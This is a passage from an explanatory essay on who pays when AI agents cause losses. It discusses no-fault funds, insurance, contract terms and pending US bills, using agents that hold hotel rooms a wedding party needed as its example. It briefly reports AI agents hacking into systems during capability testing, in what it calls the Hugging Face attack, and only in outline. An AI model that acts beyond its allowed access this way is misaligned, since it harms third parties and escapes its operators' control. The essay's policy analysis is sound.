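A current proposal in the US Senate resembles the part of Karnow's plan in which sites admit only approved agents. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). According to a summary from his office (2026), agents would get secure access to online platforms and owe a duty of loyalty to their users. That duty may protect Ana from an assistant that secretly works for a hotel chain, but it wouldn't protect the wedding party, because a loyal assistant would arguably hold spare rooms.

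### No-fault funds and insurance

A no-fault fund can require even less tracing than the Registry. Since the 1970s, New Zealand has had a public scheme that pays for treatment and lost earnings after accidental injuries, whoever caused them. In return, people mostly give up the right to sue for compensation. If a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, the scheme pays without anyone having to find out whose software was steering. But the scheme covers injuries, so it wouldn't replace the wedding party's $30,000.

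The American fund for vaccine injuries is a better model for cases where the cause is uncertain. A tax on each dose pays for it, and a published table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. Someone whose injury matches the table doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, although the government can still show that something else did.

A table for agents might include "no room available because agents held rooms and later released them". The platform's log would be enough to prove such a claim, so nobody would have to decide which of the fifteen travellers was responsible. The fund would sometimes compensate people even when the hotel would have filled up without the holds. It would also attract fraud, because a dishonest claimant could send anonymous agents to hold the rooms and then ask for compensation, which is much easier than faking a vaccine injury.

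Somebody also has to pay into the fund. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, describes an October 2026 discussion in Washington about compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks. One proposal was to copy the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law under which operators of American nuclear reactors must carry insurance and all contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than the operator's insurance covers. This arrangement suits an industry with few licensed sites and obvious accidents. With agents, the easiest companies to charge would be the few that develop the leading models. They could pass the cost on to their customers, but people who run free models at home would pay nothing.

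Companies can already buy some insurance for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines a safety standard, audits and insurance, similar to Karnow's proposal. Other insurers are more cautious, and since January 2026 standard American business policies have had optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI. Liability insurance helps only victims who can show that the insured company is liable, so if the wedding party can't win against any supplier, it can't collect from a supplier's insurer either.

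The couple could instead insure their own event. Their insurer would need to know that they lost the rooms and that the policy covers the loss, but not who held the rooms. This is the easiest way to avoid having to trace the causer, and it may be the best advice for anyone planning a wedding. But potential victims would pay the premiums, and nobody who runs or supplies an agent would have any new reason to be careful.

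### What the contracts say

Without a fund, who bears much of the cost depends on contracts that most people never read. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major provider of AI agents has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The law firm's article advises companies facing both terms like these and growing demands for liability.

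Such a term can't take away the wedding party's rights, because the wedding party never agreed to it, but it can decide who ultimately bears the loss. Suppose a court orders the supplier of Ana's assistant to pay, and the supplier proves that a flaw in the language model made the assistant's subagents hold too many rooms. If the supplier has accepted sole responsibility in its contract with the developer, it may not recover the money, and the company best able to fix the flaw would then pay nothing. A small supplier may also go bankrupt, leaving the wedding party without compensation.

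The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 (*S. 2937*), covers the liability of both developers and deployers and has a separate title on "unconscionable liability limitations". In Europe, the new directive doesn't let a manufacturer use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person, although companies can still divide the cost among themselves.

Users can also lose money on contracts their agents make. Dickinson Wright notes that, under a law nearly every American state has adopted, an electronic agent's deal can bind its user even if no human reviewed it. If the hotel charges for late cancellations, Ana might have to pay for nine rooms she never wanted. The hotel could prove its claim much more easily than the wedding party could prove its own, because the hotel has a booking in her name and doesn't need to show what filled the other 110 rooms.

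### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make the companies behind agents bear more of the cost, at least when the agents hack something. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill covers both criminal and civil liability.

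Under the main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim who loses at least $5,000 can already sue. But the law generally requires somebody to have broken in intentionally, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agents were doing. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes how the new bill would change this:

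- Operators would be liable if they knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes damage or loss by hacking.
- Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.
- Federal and state attorneys general could go to court to stop either of them.

The word "recklessly" is awkward when applied to a program, because people are reckless when they ignore a risk they know about, and a program may not know about risks in that sense. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley had earlier described the rule as applying to users who deploy agents recklessly. That version is easier to apply because a court can ask what the user knew.

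The bill seems to fit the Hugging Face attack well. OpenAI was both developer and operator, and it was testing its agents' ability to hack, so it could hardly claim not to have known about that ability. But a victim would still have to find out whose agents had broken in. The people who run RubyGems couldn't have used the bill during the four months before anyone linked the attack to OpenAI. The bill also doesn't cover the hotel case, because nobody hacked anything there.

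A related House bill, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

Neither bill had become law by 18 November, when Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed both among the proposals that the next Congress might consider. Bills that haven't passed expire when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will hold majorities in both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but President Trump has repeatedly opposed more regulation of AI and can veto a bill.
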